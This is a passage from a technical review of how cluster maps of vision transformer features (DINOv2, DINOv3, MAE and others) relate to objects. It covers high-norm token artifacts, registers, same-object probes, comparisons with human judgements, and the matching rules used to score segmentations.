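High-norm tokens can also produce a positional pattern. Darcet and colleagues found more of them near the image borders, where photographs tend to show background. In the original DINOv2, the tokens also formed vertical stripes, which the researchers traced to how the training code resized the position embeddings.

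### Registers, with and without retraining

Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network extra tokens for this purpose, called registers. Registers are learned vectors that are added to the input and discarded at the output. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, though they used four.

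The effect on finding objects varied by model. With LOST, the share of correct boxes on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the values, which already had few outliers.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, removed the outliers from already trained models. They looked for neurons that were highly active at outlier patches across many images, and found that a few dozen at most were responsible. They then copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else, which moved the outliers to the chosen patch. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons did not move the outliers.

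The researchers could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. A cluster map of those features might well show a heart that is not in the photograph.

To clean up the patch tokens, Jiang and colleagues appended one extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the outliers there. For DINOv2-Large, this raised LOST's score on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of the model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score hardly changed. When they zeroed the neurons without moving the activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's classification accuracy fell by about 20%, so the network depends on the high-norm tokens even though they appear as artifacts on a map.

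### Which models have outliers

Model size is a poor predictor of whether a network has high-norm tokens. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found them in small DeiT-III models and in OpenCLIP-Base. OpenCLIP-Base had higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge, while DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base had no high-norm tokens in their final features.

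They also distinguish high-norm tokens from high-attention tokens, which receive a lot of attention from the class token. In the giant DINOv2 model these are mostly the same tokens, but in DINOv2-Large a patch can dominate the attention map and still have an ordinary norm. So a clean attention map doesn't guarantee clean features, or vice versa. The type of feature also matters, since some patches in DINOv2-Small have unusually long keys but final tokens of ordinary length.

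Transformers that reduce their grid in stages, as CNNs do, behave differently again. In Swin, the high-norm tokens formed coherent regions of the scene instead of isolated spots. In one version of PVT, a linear probe could recover the exact position of every high-norm token, the opposite of the result for DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the information these tokens hold depends on the architecture.

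In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) offer another account, in which outliers mainly carry background texture. They used sparse autoencoders to break tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small into simpler features. Removing the five most active features lowered similarity to the original representation by 0.31% for outliers and 48.17% for registers.

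However, Varma and colleagues defined outliers as the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, a rule that selects tokens even if none is abnormal. Since DINOv2-Small has no outliers in its final features, the result may be weak evidence about outliers in larger models. Removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect, a drop of 47.05%. The specific features therefore matter less than the disturbance to the registers as a whole, as Varma and colleagues recognise.

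### NAVE's register comparison

Boubekki and colleagues used NAVE to compare DINOv2 models with and without registers. The models' scores differed little, and the researchers conclude that the artifacts mostly leave foreground objects unaffected. The table shows the percentage-point change in AP@50% when registers are present, for K = 5.

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
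| Small, main text | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Small, appendix | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Base, appendix | +1.9 | +2.8 | +1.6 |

The main text and the appendix give different scores for the Small model without registers, and on two of the three datasets the choice of score changes whether it does better or worse than the model with registers. Chance could produce differences of this size. With about 5,000 photographs in VOC 2007, each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points. The models with and without registers also come from separate training runs, which could differ by a point or so for unrelated reasons.

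In the appendix, registers raised the score in 17 of 18 comparisons across both models, three datasets and K = 3, 5 and 7. The average gain was 0.7 points for Small and 2.0 for Base, but the first version of the paper described the benefit as greater for Small.

Even a difference of zero would not show that artifacts leave the clusters on objects unchanged. The test uses the labels to choose the best cluster in each image, so a few odd patches in the sky rarely affect the score. More importantly, neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm outliers in the final features of DINOv2-Small or DINOv2-Base, the two models that NAVE compared, so the registers had little or nothing to remove.

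The gain of about 20 points for DINOv2-Large with LOST doesn't refute the conclusion either. LOST starts from the patch with the fewest similar patches, so a single outlier in the background can make it select the wrong region even when no artifact lies on the object. The conclusion may well be right, because high-norm tokens tend to appear in plain background, but that evidence comes from Darcet and colleagues. A direct test would count the high-norm tokens inside and outside labelled objects in a model that has them.

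### Checking a cluster map

The quickest check for a positional cluster is to flip the photograph left to right, assign its patches to the original centroids, and flip the resulting cluster map back. A cluster that marks the dog still covers the dog, but one that marks the left side of the frame now covers the right side of the photograph.

A left-right flip can't expose a positional cluster that forms a strip along the bottom or a ring around the border, because the flip leaves both shapes unchanged. Earlier researchers had tried to remove positional bias by averaging features over flips and rotations, but Pawlowsky and colleagues note that this similarly leaves biases that are symmetric about the centre.

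Shifting the frame reveals clusters caused by position. The user takes two 224-pixel crops from a larger photograph, one 56 pixels lower than the other. With 14-pixel patches, this offset is exactly four rows, so the two patch grids line up and the crops share 192 patches. A strip of real grass moves up four rows in the lower crop, while a strip caused by position stays at the bottom edge. Some patches may change cluster only because attention now covers different surroundings, so it helps to try several offsets.

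To check for high-norm tokens, the user can plot a histogram of the token norms and a map of where the highest ones occur. The norms should come from the same layer and feature type as the clusters, and from before the final layer normalisation, which largely evens them out. Two separate peaks in the histogram, as Baxevanakis and colleagues found for OpenCLIP-Base, are a clear sign of outliers. The cutoff has to suit the model. Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2. If a cluster consists mostly of tokens above the cutoff, the user can leave those tokens out, refit the centroids and see how the remaining patches cluster.

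Averaging the cluster maps of a few hundred unrelated photographs reveals positional clusters that are not visible in a single map. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so without labels, a top-bottom difference in the average map could come from the content or the encoder. Adding a mirrored copy of every photograph gives the set the same content on the left and right, so any left-right difference comes from the encoder.

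A blank image is also a useful test, provided the user assigns its patches to centroids fitted on photographs instead of clustering it alone. If the strip from the dog photograph appears in the blank image too, its position in the image probably causes it.

The user can then try to remove the positional part. *DINO-KNN* (2026), following *INSID3*, runs DINOv3 on one image of random noise and scales its tokens to length one. A singular value decomposition gives the strongest directions among them, which form the columns of a matrix B. For a photograph with tokens F, the method computes

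F(I − BBᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, and scales the tokens to length one again. This deletes the directions in B from every token, and the same B works for all images.

If the strip disappears after this step and the dog remains, position was the likely cause. The strongest directions may also include features that all the noise patches share, such as their grainy texture, so the projection could remove some content. *INSID3* found that the similarities on the object stayed stable.

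## Whether a cluster is an object, a part, a class or a neighbourhood

A cluster that passes the checks for position and artifacts may still mark a class, a part or a group of patches that are merely close together, instead of one object. The claim that a cluster marks one object is a claim about pairs of patches, so the direct test is to try to predict from the features of two patches whether they lie on the same object.

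### A probe for pairs of patches

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe of this kind on frozen tokens. They used photographs from ADE20K, enlarged to 518 pixels so that DINOv2 divided each into a grid of 1,369 patches. In each training round, they drew 64 patches at random from an image, formed pairs from them, and trained the probe to predict whether the two patches in a pair, with tokens x and y, lay on the same object.

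They compared several forms of probe. The linear one is σ(w·x + w·y + b), where x and y are the features of the two patches, w and b are learned, and σ converts the sum into a probability. It scores each patch separately and adds the scores, which can't work well for this task. Suppose w·x is 1 for dog patches and 0 for lawn patches. Two dog patches then score 2, two lawn patches score 0, and a mixed pair scores 1. The mixed pair's score lies between the scores of the two matching pairs, so no threshold can separate it from both.

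The quadratic probe is σ(xᵀWy + b), where x and y are the feature vectors of two tokens and W is a symmetric matrix of learned weights. It multiplies values in x by values in y. If dog patches have the value +1 along some direction and lawn patches have −1, the product is +1 for two dog patches or two lawn patches, and −1 for one of each. A restricted version with a diagonal W multiplies each dimension of x only by the same dimension of y.

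The pointwise probe classifies each of the two patches separately, which gives two probability distributions, p and q, over either object classes or individual objects. It takes p·q as the probability that the patches match. The probe would do well if each patch's token already contained a clean label.

In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. Li and colleagues infer that the information is spread over many dimensions, because the full quadratic probe did better than the diagonal one. They also infer that the information goes beyond class, because the quadratic probe did better than the pointwise probe for classes. The table gives the quadratic probe's best accuracy for each model.

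| Model | Accuracy at best layer (%) | Depth of that layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3 | 0.13 |
| Always predicting "different" | 72.6 | – |

The baseline in the last row is high because only 27.4% of the random pairs lie on the same object. Another simple rule, which predicts "same" whenever the distance between two patch embeddings is below a learned threshold, reached 77.2%. DINOv2-Large scored well above both at 90.2%, but with an error rate of 9.8% it could still miss more than a third of the same-object pairs.

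Li and colleagues also report that the quadratic probe did better than cosine similarity, which would mean that the tokens contain more information about objects than a cluster map can use. But their printed formula for the cosine baseline has a minus sign before the similarity, which would make similar patches less likely to count as the same object. If the minus sign is more than a misprint, the comparison is biased against cosine similarity.

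### Why clustering can miss what a probe finds

Because k-means splits features along their largest differences, it can miss a distinction that occupies only a few directions. Suppose a photograph contains two identical cars, each half paintwork and half glass. Paintwork and glass differ by 6 units along one direction, and the two cars differ by 2 units along another. With K = 2, the clusters are paintwork and glass. A quadratic probe with all its weight on the second direction would separate the two cars perfectly, regardless of material.

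Many small differences can hide the distinction as effectively as one large difference. If the features also vary independently along 1,000 other dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, the squared distance between two patches averages 500 on the same car and 504 on different cars. Individual pairs vary around these averages by about 22, so it is almost impossible to tell from the distance between two patches whether they are on the same car.

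Li and colleagues give some evidence that real features have this structure. They made an image with four copies of one red car, A to D, all aligned the same way with the patch grid. They subtracted each patch token on car A from the token of the matching patch on B, C and D. Since matching patches look the same, this should remove most of what the tokens encode about appearance. The differences formed three separate groups, one each for B, C and D, along just three principal components.

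The groups could also come from position. If tokens contain a simple code for row and column, every patch on car B differs from its counterpart on car A by the same displacement, and cars C and D each have a different displacement. This would produce three tight groups even if the network did not represent objects. Li and colleagues prove that only position embeddings can make attention treat two identical patches differently, so for identical objects, any information about which object a patch belongs to must derive from the patch's position.

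### Instance and class

To see how the grouping changes through the network, Li and colleagues built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They applied the probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, the probe gave high scores to patches with similar surfaces, including the boat's hull. In middle layers, a patch on one car matched mainly the rest of that car. In later layers, the patch matched all the red cars.

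Li and colleagues followed the change more closely in a simpler image of two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12, pairs with one patch on each car scored near 0, which is correct. Their scores then rose, and by the last of the 24 layers many were close to 1. Position also became harder to decode from the tokens, and a position probe's error increased markedly at layer 21. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to distinguish similar objects and later replaces this information with information about class.

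That would explain why a last-layer cluster map often gives two cars one colour. But the probe may have gained little accuracy from learning to tell two cars apart. *Objects as Addresses* (2026), a study of how attention separates objects of the same category, reconstructed the ADE20K protocol and found that only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of one category. A probe could get all of these wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. For the same kind of pairs drawn from PASCAL VOC photographs, knowing only whether two patches had the same category gave an AUC of 0.948. The AUC is the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

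*Objects as Addresses* therefore used a stricter test. Both patches always lie on objects of the same category in the same image, and pairs on one object are as common as pairs on two objects at every offset. For example, a pair on one zebra, three rows and one column apart, is balanced by a pair with the same offset that spans two zebras. Neither category nor distance then predicts whether two patches lie on the same object. Without the balancing by offset, distance alone would have given an AUC of 0.79 on COCO photographs.

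Under these conditions, cosine similarity between tokens did poorly. For eight Base-size models, each at its best layer, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.63. DINOv2 scored 0.56 on both datasets. A cluster map of tokens relies on this comparison, so it will often merge two zebras even when it separates zebras from grass very well.

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that a trained probe was less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2-Large and 12.5 in DINOv3-Large. Matching the pairs for distance or object size hardly changed the gap. The gap was only 4.8 and 6.0 points, respectively, for a classifier that simply applied a threshold to cosine similarity.

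Singal concludes that the features group objects by class more than plain similarity reveals. The probe's training could also explain the difference between the probe and the cosine classifier. If most non-matching training pairs have different classes, the probe can succeed by learning to detect class, whereas the cosine classifier can only adjust its threshold. Training the probe on many pairs of different objects from the same class would help decide between the explanations.

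There is also evidence that late layers still distinguish identical objects. *Objects as Addresses* pasted two copies of one zebra onto a photograph and recorded where each patch's attention landed on average. In layer 10 of 12, in both DINOv2-Base and DINOv3-Base, the patches of each copy attended to a different region. When one copy moved, its region moved by about 4.6 patches and the other copy's region by about 1. Queries are linear functions of the normalised tokens that enter the layer, so those tokens must contain something that separates the copies. In DINOv2-Large, a head in layer 22 of 24 also told individual people in photographs apart, with an AUC of 0.955. The change that Li and colleagues observed in late layers may therefore be in what their probe detects most easily, rather than a loss of the information.

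### How the signal falls with distance

Patches on one object are usually close together, so a same-object probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal examined this by taking only pairs that do lie on the same object and recording how the probe's probability of a match changed with the distance d between them, measured in patches. The curve had the form

P(same) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

Here λ is the distance over which the first term falls to 37% of its value, and c is the level that remains at long range. With DINOv3-Large on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 patches, or 88 pixels, and c was about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve, with a λ of 7.6.

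Large objects contain more pairs of distant patches, so the probe does worst on them. On ADE20K, it correctly matched 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects, which covered two to four patches, and 61.6% on those covering at least 64. Size matters little once distance is fixed. For pairs three to six patches apart, the average probability in DINOv3 was 0.66 or 0.67 in every size group.

Singal found the decay with three kinds of probe and takes it to be a property of the features. But he trained all three on the same kind of pairs. He balanced the number of matching and non-matching pairs but does not describe balancing their distances during training. Distant patches in ordinary photographs are less likely to share an object, so a probe that can recover position from the tokens can fit its training pairs better by predicting a lower probability of a match at greater distances. The decay may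 partly come from this pattern in photographs. A probe trained on distance-matched pairs, like those in *Objects as Addresses*, might produce a flatter curve.

Singal expects some decay, because features vary smoothly across an image, and puts more weight on the level c. He interprets c as a sign of class, because same-class objects tend to be confused more in layers where c is higher. He regards this as only an illustration, since there are just four layers per model. A value of 0.43 is evidence of grouping at long range only if patches equally far apart on different objects have a clearly lower probability.

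These probes detect more than nearness. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, drew two identical blobs of one colour, 5 to 12 pixels apart, and trained the quadratic probe to tell whether two patches lay on the same blob. The probe reached 98.7% accuracy for DINOv2-Base. They then broke up the outlines by rotating the patches or shuffling them within each blob, and the higher of the two accuracies was 87.2%. Across seven models, this drop was between 6.1 and 11.9 points. An unbroken outline therefore helps the probe, although most of its accuracy remains without one.

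Tartaglini and Lepori traced part of this effect to attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when it continues the outline. Disabling five such heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. They call these results positive but somewhat preliminary.

### Parts and partly hidden objects

ADE20K also labels parts, such as the handle of a mug, so Singal could test whether the probe separates a part from the rest of its object. The probe matched a patch on the part with a patch on the whole as often as it matched two patches on the whole. This suggests that the tokens of a part contain information about the object it belongs to. But the probe was trained on labels that count the handle as part of the mug, which rewarded it for ignoring any difference between them. K-means uses no labels and can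 easily put the handle in its own cluster. A probe trained on part labels might also separate the two, since features can encode both the part and the object.

Partly hidden objects at first appeared easier for the probe, which scored 8 to 10 points higher on them. Singal found that this gap came from size, because the partly hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and closer to the centre. After matching for size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2.

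Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, found that occlusion does matter when the task is to tell from the features which colour goes with which shape in a scene of several objects. They rendered scenes of simple solids and lowered the camera in steps so that the objects hid more of one another. The share of this pairing information that a probe could recover from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. The measure excludes information about which colours and shapes were present.

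The two results are compatible. The probe for colours and shapes read the class token together with the average of all patch tokens, and averaging mixes the tokens of neighbouring objects. In another test with 18 coloured shapes per image, a probe that could select among the individual patch tokens recovered 92.2% of the information about which combinations were present, compared with 48.5% from the class token alone. This is a reason to look for objects in dense features.

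### A comparison with people

Human judgements provide a different standard from labelled outlines, because people find some objects harder to group than others. Adeli and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them, one always at the centre, and asked whether the dots lay on the same object. Each of the 255 photographs had four versions, with the dots near or far apart and on the same object or different objects, for a total of 1,020 trials. The distances were the same whether or not the dots shared an object, so the students could not answer from distance alone.

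People were right 90% of the time. They answered faster when the dots were on the same object. Greater distance between the dots slowed them down when the dots were on the same object, but made little difference when the dots were on different objects. Distance within an object therefore affects people as well as neural networks, although people's slower correct answers are not the same effect as a weaker match between features.

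Adeli and colleagues trained their two-layer network on about 30,000 similar dot pairs and tested it on the trials that people had seen. They also trained a second network of the same kind to predict the average reaction time on each trial. The table gives the first network's accuracy and the rank correlation between the second network's predictions and the actual reaction times, all from last-layer features of Base-size models.

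| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | 91.9 | 0.348 |
| DINOv2 transformer | 89.0 | 0.324 |
| DINOv3 CNN, trained to imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.321 |
| MAE transformer | 80.7 | 0.313 |
| DINO transformer | 76.5 | 0.298 |
| Supervised transformer, larger dataset | 72.2 | 0.247 |
| Supervised transformer, ImageNet | 70.6 | 0.249 |
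| Supervised CNN, larger dataset | 67.4 | 0.235 |
| Supervised CNN, ImageNet | 60.0 | 0.197 |

The correlations look low partly because reaction times are noisy. When Adeli and colleagues divided the participants into two halves at random, the halves' average times correlated at only 0.42. They treat this as a ceiling and report DINOv3's score as 0.83 of it. But a perfect model could exceed 0.42, because its predictions would not contain the noise that is in each half's averages. By the standard formula for reliability, it would correlate with one half at about √0.42, or 0.65. On that scale DINOv3 reaches about 0.54. The ranking of the models stays the same, but DINOv3 is further from matching human behaviour than it appears from the reported 0.83.

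For each photograph, Adeli and colleagues compared the features at the central dot with those of every other patch, using plain cosine similarity, the quantity behind a cluster map. They then measured how well this similarity separated the object from everything else. Across the nine models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the fit to reaction times.

They then changed the similarities directly by retraining the last block of each supervised model to match DINOv3's table of patch similarities while it continued to classify images. Gram anchoring protects the same kind of table. Accuracy on the dots rose by roughly 8 to 18 points. For the two supervised transformers, the fit to reaction times rose from 0.59 of the ceiling to 0.72 for one and 0.70 for the other. Matching only DINOv3's class token produced no gain, so the pattern of similarities between patches matters for this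 task, beyond any benefit of learning from a better model.

This is good evidence that similarity in DINOv3 often follows objects as people see them. It is weaker evidence that similarity separates individuals of the same class, because most patches outside the central object are background or belong to other classes.

### Why the studies disagree about MAE

Li and colleagues rank MAE well below a supervised transformer (76.3% against 84.2%), while Adeli and colleagues rank it well above (80.7% against 70.6% and 72.2%). The studies differ in several ways, so the results may not contradict each other.

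The choice of layer probably explains part of it. Adeli and colleagues used the last layer of every model, while Li and colleagues used the best layer for each. The supervised model in Li and colleagues' study performed best only 39% of the way through the network, and other tests have shown that supervised models lose local detail towards the end, so using the last layer puts them at a disadvantage.

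The readouts differ too. Adeli and colleagues joined the two feature vectors and passed them through a small network, while Li and colleagues used the quadratic form. But the quadratic form alone can't explain MAE's low score. Tartaglini and Lepori used the same form on the identical blobs, with the best layer of each model, and MAE reached 99.0%, compared with 95.5% for supervised transformers.

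Their result may depend on the choice of pairs. Two identical blobs have the same class and colour, so a model gains nothing from recognising classes. In the ADE20K pairs, class is a strong cue, which favours a model trained on class labels. *Objects as Addresses* includes a strict test that also removes class as a cue. In that test, MAE's tokens did slightly better than the supervised model's, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.59 on COCO. The gap was much wider for attention weights, at 0.77 against 0.63.

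The last difference between the studies is model size. Li and colleagues tested Large models, while the other three studies used Base models for this comparison. Singal also tested a Large MAE, at a single layer, and found an AUC of just 0.54 with a quadratic probe. No study has varied size, layer, readout and pairs one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Anyone claiming that a model "lacks objects" should specify all four.

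*Objects as Addresses* clustered patches by their final tokens and compared the clusters with the true instances, using the adjusted Rand index on object patches only. MAE scored 0.177 and the supervised model 0.252, even though MAE's attention separated instances better. Judging MAE by its last-layer cluster map would therefore miss much of what it encodes about objects.

### Object information in queries, keys and values

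If the final tokens merge individuals, other vectors might keep them apart. Rawlekar and colleagues looked for object information in every attention head of DINO models, not just those in the last layer. For each head, they computed how similar the patches' queries were to one another, did the same for the keys and the values, and averaged the three similarity matrices. They then clustered the heads by these averages and kept the cluster that contained the most last-layer heads.

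The selected heads came from several layers, with many in layers 8 to 10 of a 12-layer model. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer often fell outside the cluster. Rawlekar and colleagues tested the selection in TokenCut, the graph method that separates an object from its background. With DINOv3, selecting heads only from the last layer raised the share of correct boxes on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 26.0% to 27.5%, and selecting them from all layers raised it to 30.8%. With DINOv2, selecting heads from all layers raised the share from 16.2% to 25.7%.

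Combining the three feature types to select heads worked better than using any one of them. Keys were the best single choice, followed by values and then queries, the same order LOST gave for DINO. MAE also had object information in several layers, but its similarity maps were noisier. These results concern separating objects from background. Rawlekar and colleagues state that their method does not divide the foreground into individual objects.

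*Objects as Addresses*, by contrast, found that in the heads that best separated objects of the same category, queries, keys and attention weights carried the most information about which individual object a patch belonged to. Values carried the most information about the patch's category. In the strict test on PASCAL VOC, DINOv2's attention weights had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for values and 0.56 for tokens.

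This seems to be because patches of one object attend to the same region of the image. A person's head and torso may have dissimilar tokens, but in one DINOv2 attention head both attend on average to nearly the same position. In photographs with several people, this average position, which is only two coordinates, distinguished two parts of one person from the same two parts on different people with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity.

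The shared regions depend on what the current photograph shows, so they are not just the positional effect of neighbouring patches each attending nearby. *Objects as Addresses* tested this by replacing the real attention first with a pattern that depends only on distance, then with attention from another photograph. In DINOv2, the AUC fell from 0.870 to about 0.52 in both cases.

The study also made a form of cluster map from this information. Averaged over many images, a head's keys follow a smooth pattern across the grid, approximately

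k(r, c) ≈ b₀ + r·b₁ + c·b₂ + r²·b₃ + c²·b₄ + rc·b₅,

where r and c are the row and column, and each b is a vector. The dot products of a patch's query with b₁ to b₅ give five numbers that describe which region the query favours. The term with b₀ is the same for every location, so the softmax cancels it.

*Objects as Addresses* clustered these five numbers with mean-shift, which takes a radius instead of K and repeatedly moves each vector to the average of its neighbours. On 1,587 COCO photographs with at least two objects of one category, the adjusted Rand index for object patches was 0.615. Mean-shift scored 0.289 on DINOv2's final tokens, 0.325 on patch coordinates alone, and 0.403 on tokens and coordinates together.

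These maps need labels to choose both the head and the radius, and the score leaves out the background, which breaks into fragments. They therefore can't replace an ordinary cluster map for showing what the whole scene contains. They do show that one network can support both a map that merges two buses and a map that separates them.

### One cluster over two cars, two clusters over one bus

When one cluster covers two cars, the map is evidence that their patches are similar at that layer, compared with the rest of the image. The model may still treat the cars as separate objects and be able to tell them apart. K may be too small to separate them, or the difference between them may lie in too few directions to affect k-means.

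When one cluster covers two cars, the user can first cluster its patches again with K = 2. If the new border runs between the cars, their features differ, though the difference may be due to paint or lighting. If the border separates windows from bodywork on both cars, the differences between parts outweigh any difference between the cars. The user can then try a middle layer, or the attention patterns of a head known to separate individuals. A probe gives stronger evidence, provided that its training and test sets include many pairs of patches from two different cars, and that same-car and different-car pairs are balanced for distance.

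Separate colours on the map for the two cars would not settle the question either, because the cars may differ in paint or lighting. A more direct test is to paste in an exact copy of one car and repeat the map with the copy in several places. If the original and the copy always get different colours, and each car keeps its own colour, then appearance can't be the reason. The difference must come from location and surroundings, because nothing else distinguishes identical objects.

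A single bus can also be split into two clusters for several reasons. If the border follows the line between glass and metal, the clusters probably mark parts or materials. If it cuts across a uniform side panel, it may come from a neighbourhood effect or from k-means dividing a gradual change. A bus 20 patches long extends well beyond the range that Singal measured. With a λ of 5.5 patches, the distance-dependent part of the signal between its two ends would fall to about 3% of its starting value.

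To test whether the features still link the two halves of the bus, the user can apply a same-object probe to pairs of tokens that cross the border and to pairs within each half, matched for distance and offset. If both kinds of pair get similar scores, the tokens encode one bus despite the two colours. If the crossing pairs score much lower, the information the probe can read is also divided, and the object claim fails for that bus at that layer. Even clearly similar scores would leave the use claim open. Li and colleagues took a first step towards testing that claim by scrambling the part of each token that their probe reads.

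## Scoring cluster maps against labelled objects and untrained networks

Scoring a cluster map against human labels requires a rule for matching clusters to objects, and the same map can score poorly or almost perfectly depending on the rule. A high score also has to be compared with a baseline, because untrained networks find many objects too, as do algorithms that group pixels by colour.

### Choosing the best box

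Boubekki and colleagues compute AP@50%, the share of images with a correctly located object, by using the labels to choose the best box in each image. This can raise the score a great deal. If each of five boxes independently had a 13% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct in about half of the images (1 − 0.87⁵).

LOST and TokenCut must choose one box without using the labels. The current version of the NAVE paper calls it notable that NAVE, at 63.1% on PASCAL VOC 2007, beats LOST, at 61.9%, but the two scores come from different tasks. Even SLIC, which uses no network, reaches 53.3% when the labels are used to choose among its segments. DINO-seg, which uses a trained DINO transformer without using the labels to choose, reaches 45.8%.

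The method of drawing the box also matters. An outer box is the smallest box that contains the segment. For an inner box, the algorithm centres the box on the segment's median row and column, then extends it each way by the distance to the nearer edge of the segment. Despite the name, an inner box can include patches outside the segment.

Suppose a boat's triangular sail fills half of a labelled box of 10 × 10 patches, and a cluster covers the sail exactly. The outer box matches the label. The inner box is only seven columns wide, because the median column is the seventh, three columns from the nearer edge. It is seven rows high for the same reason. Its IoU with the label is therefore 49/100, and a perfect cluster counts as a failure. Outer boxes can instead be too large, since a thin strand of stray patches can stretch them far beyond the object.

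In the first version of the paper, DINO scored 74.3% with outer boxes and 62.7% with inner ones. It was 1.3 points ahead of DINOv2 with outer boxes but 3.3 points behind with inner ones, so the choice of box changes which encoder looks better.

The number of clusters can also distort comparisons between methods. Using a ResNet50 trained with DINO, NAVE scored 63.5% with five clusters, while CRAFT, another method for extracting concepts from features, scored 30.5% with ten. Much of CRAFT's deficit could come from using more clusters, because NAVE's score fell from 61.2% to 44.1% when Boubekki and colleagues increased the number of clusters from five to seven for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet.

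### Matching clusters to classes

One-to-one matching, which Yu and colleagues used, is the strictest common rule for scoring clusters shared across a dataset. The user sets the number of clusters equal to the number of classes, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs each cluster with a class to give the highest total IoU.

Zadaianchuk, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations*, point out that this rule can penalise reasonable clusters. If one cluster contains standing people and another sitting people, only one can be matched to "person", and the other gets an IoU of zero.

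Many-to-one matching avoids this by giving each cluster the class it overlaps most. If O(k, c) is the number of pixels in cluster k that have label c, the rule is

π(k) = argmax_c O(k, c),

as *Temporally Consistent Unsupervised Segmentation for Mobile Robot Perception* (2025) defines it. Several clusters can then share a class.

For example, a dataset might have 60 patches of people, 30 of grass and 10 of chairs. K-means with K = 3 puts 35 patches of standing people in one cluster, 25 of sitting people in another, and all the grass and chairs in the third. One-to-one matching pairs the standing people with "person" (IoU 35/60), the mixed cluster with "grass" (30/40) and the sitting people with "chair" (0), for an mIoU of 0.44. Many-to-one matching labels both clusters of people "person" and raises the mIoU to 0.58. Chairs still score zero because they have no cluster of their own.

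Zadaianchuk and colleagues note that many-to-one matching leads to a perfect score as the number of clusters grows. With one cluster per patch, every patch in the example gets its correct label, whatever the features are.

With a moderate number of clusters, though, the rule can show what one-to-one matching misses. *Patch-level Kernel Alignment for Dense Self-Supervised Learning* (Yeo, Jang and Kim, 2025) clustered the features of several encoders on PASCAL VOC and, when there were more clusters than classes, merged clusters to fit the classes. The table shows the mIoU, with the score of a linear layer trained on labels for comparison.

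| Features | K = number of classes | K = 300 | K = 500 | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 4.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 50.2 |
| iBOT | 4.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 66.1 |
| CrIBo | 18.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 71.6 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 12.2 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 74.2 |

DINO and iBOT are almost tied under one-to-one matching, but iBOT is far ahead with 500 clusters and with a linear layer. CrIBo, which uses clusters of patches in training, beats DINOv2 at every K but loses to it with the linear layer. A low score under one-to-one matching is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks information about classes.

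Whether several clusters should share one label depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026), a study of how to score segmentations, recommends many-to-one matching when the pieces are a legitimate way of dividing the object, such as a long, thin object recovered as several adjacent fragments. But if the score is meant to measure whether the map gives an object a single colour, merging the fragments hides the cases where it doesn't.

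### Choosing labels image by image

The most generous rule picks the best label for each segment separately in every image, so the same cluster can be labelled "dog" in one photograph and "sofa" in the next. *Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022), a review of methods for dividing videos into actions, similarly reports that matching clusters to labels within a single video gives the highest scores, because the matching only has to hold for that video.

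Boubekki and colleagues applied this rule to a subset of COCO, using a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They compared NAVE with PiCIE, a 2021 method that learns to segment images without labels by keeping its clusters consistent under geometric changes to the image.

| Method and rule | Pixels correct (%) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PiCIE, without choosing labels per image | 50.3 | 14.9 |
| PiCIE, best label per image | 69.9 | 31.5 |
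| NAVE, block 4, best label per image | 76.3 | 42.7 |
| NAVE, blocks 3–4, best label per image | 81.0 | 51.8 |
| NAVE, blocks 2–4, best label per image | 93.5 | 82.6 |

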